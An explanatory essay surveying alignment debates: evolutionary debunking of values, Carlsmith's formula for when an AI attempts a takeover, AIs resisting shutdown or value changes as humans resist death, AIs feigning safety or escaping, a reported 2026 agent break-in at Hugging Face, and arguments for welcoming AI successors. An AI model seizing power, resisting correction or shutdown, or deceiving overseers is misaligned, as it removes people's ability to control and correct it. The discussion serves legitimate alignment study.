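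Much of the appeal of matching human conditions was that developers might get human values without understanding how they form. They can do that only if they rely on the easy argument. Any improvement to human nature, such as removing spite, weakens that argument by taking the AI further from the human range. Testing and tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings would provide more evidence, but Byrnes doubts they would be enough by themselves.

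### Does the origin of our values count against them?

Some philosophers think people should trust their values less once they know where those values came from. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then find out that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Selection favored values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

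Some of these arguments are local and challenge particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others are global and challenge all moral values at once. A sound global argument would make alignment hopeless, because developers would have no reason to prefer one target over another. Dale and Saad claim only that anyone choosing values for a powerful AI has to take these arguments into account. They describe the arguments' standing as extremely controversial and don't claim that the arguments succeed.

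A natural reply is that morality, like etiquette, depends on human attitudes, so there is no independent truth for evolution to have missed. Dale and Saad think this only partly protects moral beliefs from being undermined by evidence about their origins. On one such view, the moral facts are whatever people's attitudes would settle into after fully informed reflection. Someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief on such reflection because of facts about how it evolved, in which case evidence of its origin would still be evidence against it.

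Local debunking is more plausible, and it is a particular problem for the proposal to match human conditions. Developers who recreate the conditions that produced human values also get revenge and tribalism, and have to correct them afterwards. If they instead ask an AI to follow people's considered preferences, they can hope that people will reject revenge or tribalism when they think about it.

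The AI could also discover these arguments and change its values after release. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because the premises are scattered throughout ordinary knowledge and the AI might notice that something was missing. Teaching it to accept only the good arguments is also risky, because an AI that learned to reject speciesism as a product of tribal instincts might reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. An AI that evolved on a simulated savanna would have an even stronger argument against its own values, since engineers would have chosen the selection pressures, much as someone designed the pill.

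Dale and Saad recommend that AIs err towards changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because a wrong response could make almost any safe and powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one would not by itself make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but must not adopt a goal that destroys the whole future. This caution would also preserve some bad values, so they want people to be able to correct the AI later.

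They suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would be unlikely to mislead the rest. If three members each had an independent 10 per cent chance of accepting a disastrous argument, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in 1,000. If the members were identical, it would still be one in ten. AIs from the same simulated childhood would probably be closer to identical than independent, so a parliament would need members with different upbringings or drives. It would also be too slow for some uses, such as driving, where doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing.

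### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks much of the debate sets the wrong standard. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that current training methods will give AIs a messy mix of strange drives, that the world such an AI most wants will be worthless to people, and that a superintelligence will be able to create it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, and he accepts that pursuing slightly wrong values with extreme power could ruin the future. But he argues that this matters most for an AI that people intend to leave in charge of everything, and he doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one.

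He would aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. He describes such an opportunity in terms of how satisfied the AI is without taking it, how much the AI wants the power, how much it fears failure and how strongly it objects to the act itself. A simple formula shows how these considerations might interact. Let *S* be the value to the AI of its best permitted option, *W* the value of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, *p* the chance of success and *I* its aversion to the act. The AI will attempt a takeover when

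*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*.

With *S* = 60, *W* = 100, *F* = 0 and *I* = 10, it will try only if *p* is above 0.7. If success is 99 per cent certain, *I* has to be at least 39 to stop it.

The formula doesn't include whether people would like the world the AI wants to create. An AI with perfect human values might also put *W* at 100, because it could do so much good with the power. Carlsmith argues that the usual reasons to expect a takeover apply to such an AI about as much as to one with strange values. Making an AI's long-term goals more human would therefore improve the result of a takeover without necessarily making one less likely.

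Human-like values could make an AI harder to control. As Carlsmith notes, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed. Developers want an AI to accept the equivalents, being shut down and having its values changed. An AI that valued its life and independence as people do would have the same reasons to refuse.

Carlsmith illustrates his alternative with two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it meets. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little, yet two people can both be trustworthy in a new situation. Similarly, an image classifier may make mistakes that no human would make and still recognise nearly every cat people show it.

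He also thinks that this kind of motive tolerates errors better than a long-term goal does. An AI that tries to make the most cat-like image possible will exploit any flaw in its concept of a cat, whereas one that only sorts photographs usually won't. Rejecting dishonest actions is more like sorting. An honest person isn't trying to maximize honesty in the world, and won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules against seizing power lead to a takeover.

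Carlsmith's view has several weaknesses, most of which he discusses himself. If a rule blocks one route to power, an AI with a long-term goal may look for another that the rule doesn't mention. If the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, and if it has too much, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. An AI could also pretend to be safe. Human concepts have a real advantage too, because an AI with strange ones is harder to predict. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current models behave in situations unlike their training, but he wrote this before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a reason to take less comfort.

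If he is right, though, developers don't need to reproduce human drives, childhoods or selection pressures to make an AI safe enough to use. He calls motives human-like if they are built from human concepts, even if no person has those motives. An AI that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would therefore have human-like motives. Language models already learn many human concepts from text, without a body or a family.

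Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in AIs smarter than people. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, with limited opportunities to do harm, will help researchers find something better. Byrnes would also limit the AI's role, but he wants its motives to be more human. He currently prefers a plan to build an AI with the temperament of an argumentative researcher, which would read everything, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tell people what it had concluded. The AI might escape and act on its conclusions itself if it cared too much about the future, or fail to work on what mattered if it cared too little. Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but likes the others even less.

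Another motive that might make an AI safe is an aversion to risk much stronger than most people's. William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have proposed giving AIs this motive so that they would accept a small guaranteed payment instead of gambling on a takeover. For example, if a payment gave an AI 99.9 per cent of the satisfaction it could ever have, it would turn down a 99 per cent chance of getting everything. Byrnes objects that this works only while people control what the AI receives. An AI that could earn money on its own would have little reason to care about their offers, and its fear of other dangerous AIs might give it a reason to escape and deal with them itself. A reader who had defended the idea agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw, but thought it mattered only if protecting the world from such AIs was very difficult.

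### Would a human-like successor be worth having?

Some people would accept an AI that took over if it were enough like us. Kwa's plan to evolve a successor species depends on that view. Byrnes tentatively makes a weaker claim. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, he might prefer it to leave behind minds with social instincts, because they would be more likely to carry some human values into the future.

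Others go further. Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" Viteri relied on, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. If preferring our own species is only an evolved bias, as some debunking arguments suggest, the accusation has some force. But a person can think that digital minds matter as much as human ones, and even hope that they will outlive us, and still object to their killing or ruling over the humans who already exist.

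In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He accepts that some might be, but thinks people who welcome any successor are picturing AIs as their children. He says comparing AIs to the companies people create would be just as accurate. AI descendants might fill the universe with their own strange kind of art, or an automated PepsiCo might fill it with its own strange kind of profit. An AI with human drives and a human upbringing would deserve the comparison with children more than most AIs, which is the best argument for welcoming it as a successor. Its makers would still have to know that the drives had worked as intended before they gave up control.

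Developers who wanted a worthy successor would also have to make it conscious and know that they had succeeded. A successor that behaved like a person but felt nothing might fill the galaxy with imitations of friendship that no one experienced. If it did have feelings, its makers would have obligations to it from the start. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people should avoid creating a conscious AI until they know much more, since they could not undo its creation. Developers who wanted a tool that people could freely edit and switch off would have good reason not to make it conscious.

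Finally, Byrnes says that if an AI came to control the future, anything missing from its values might be missing forever, unless it deferred to people. That could include drives such as play, love and loneliness, which he thinks developers could leave out of a first AI without making it less safe. For example, an AI that never felt any connection to laughter might build a kind and prosperous world with no jokes in it and see nothing wrong with that.
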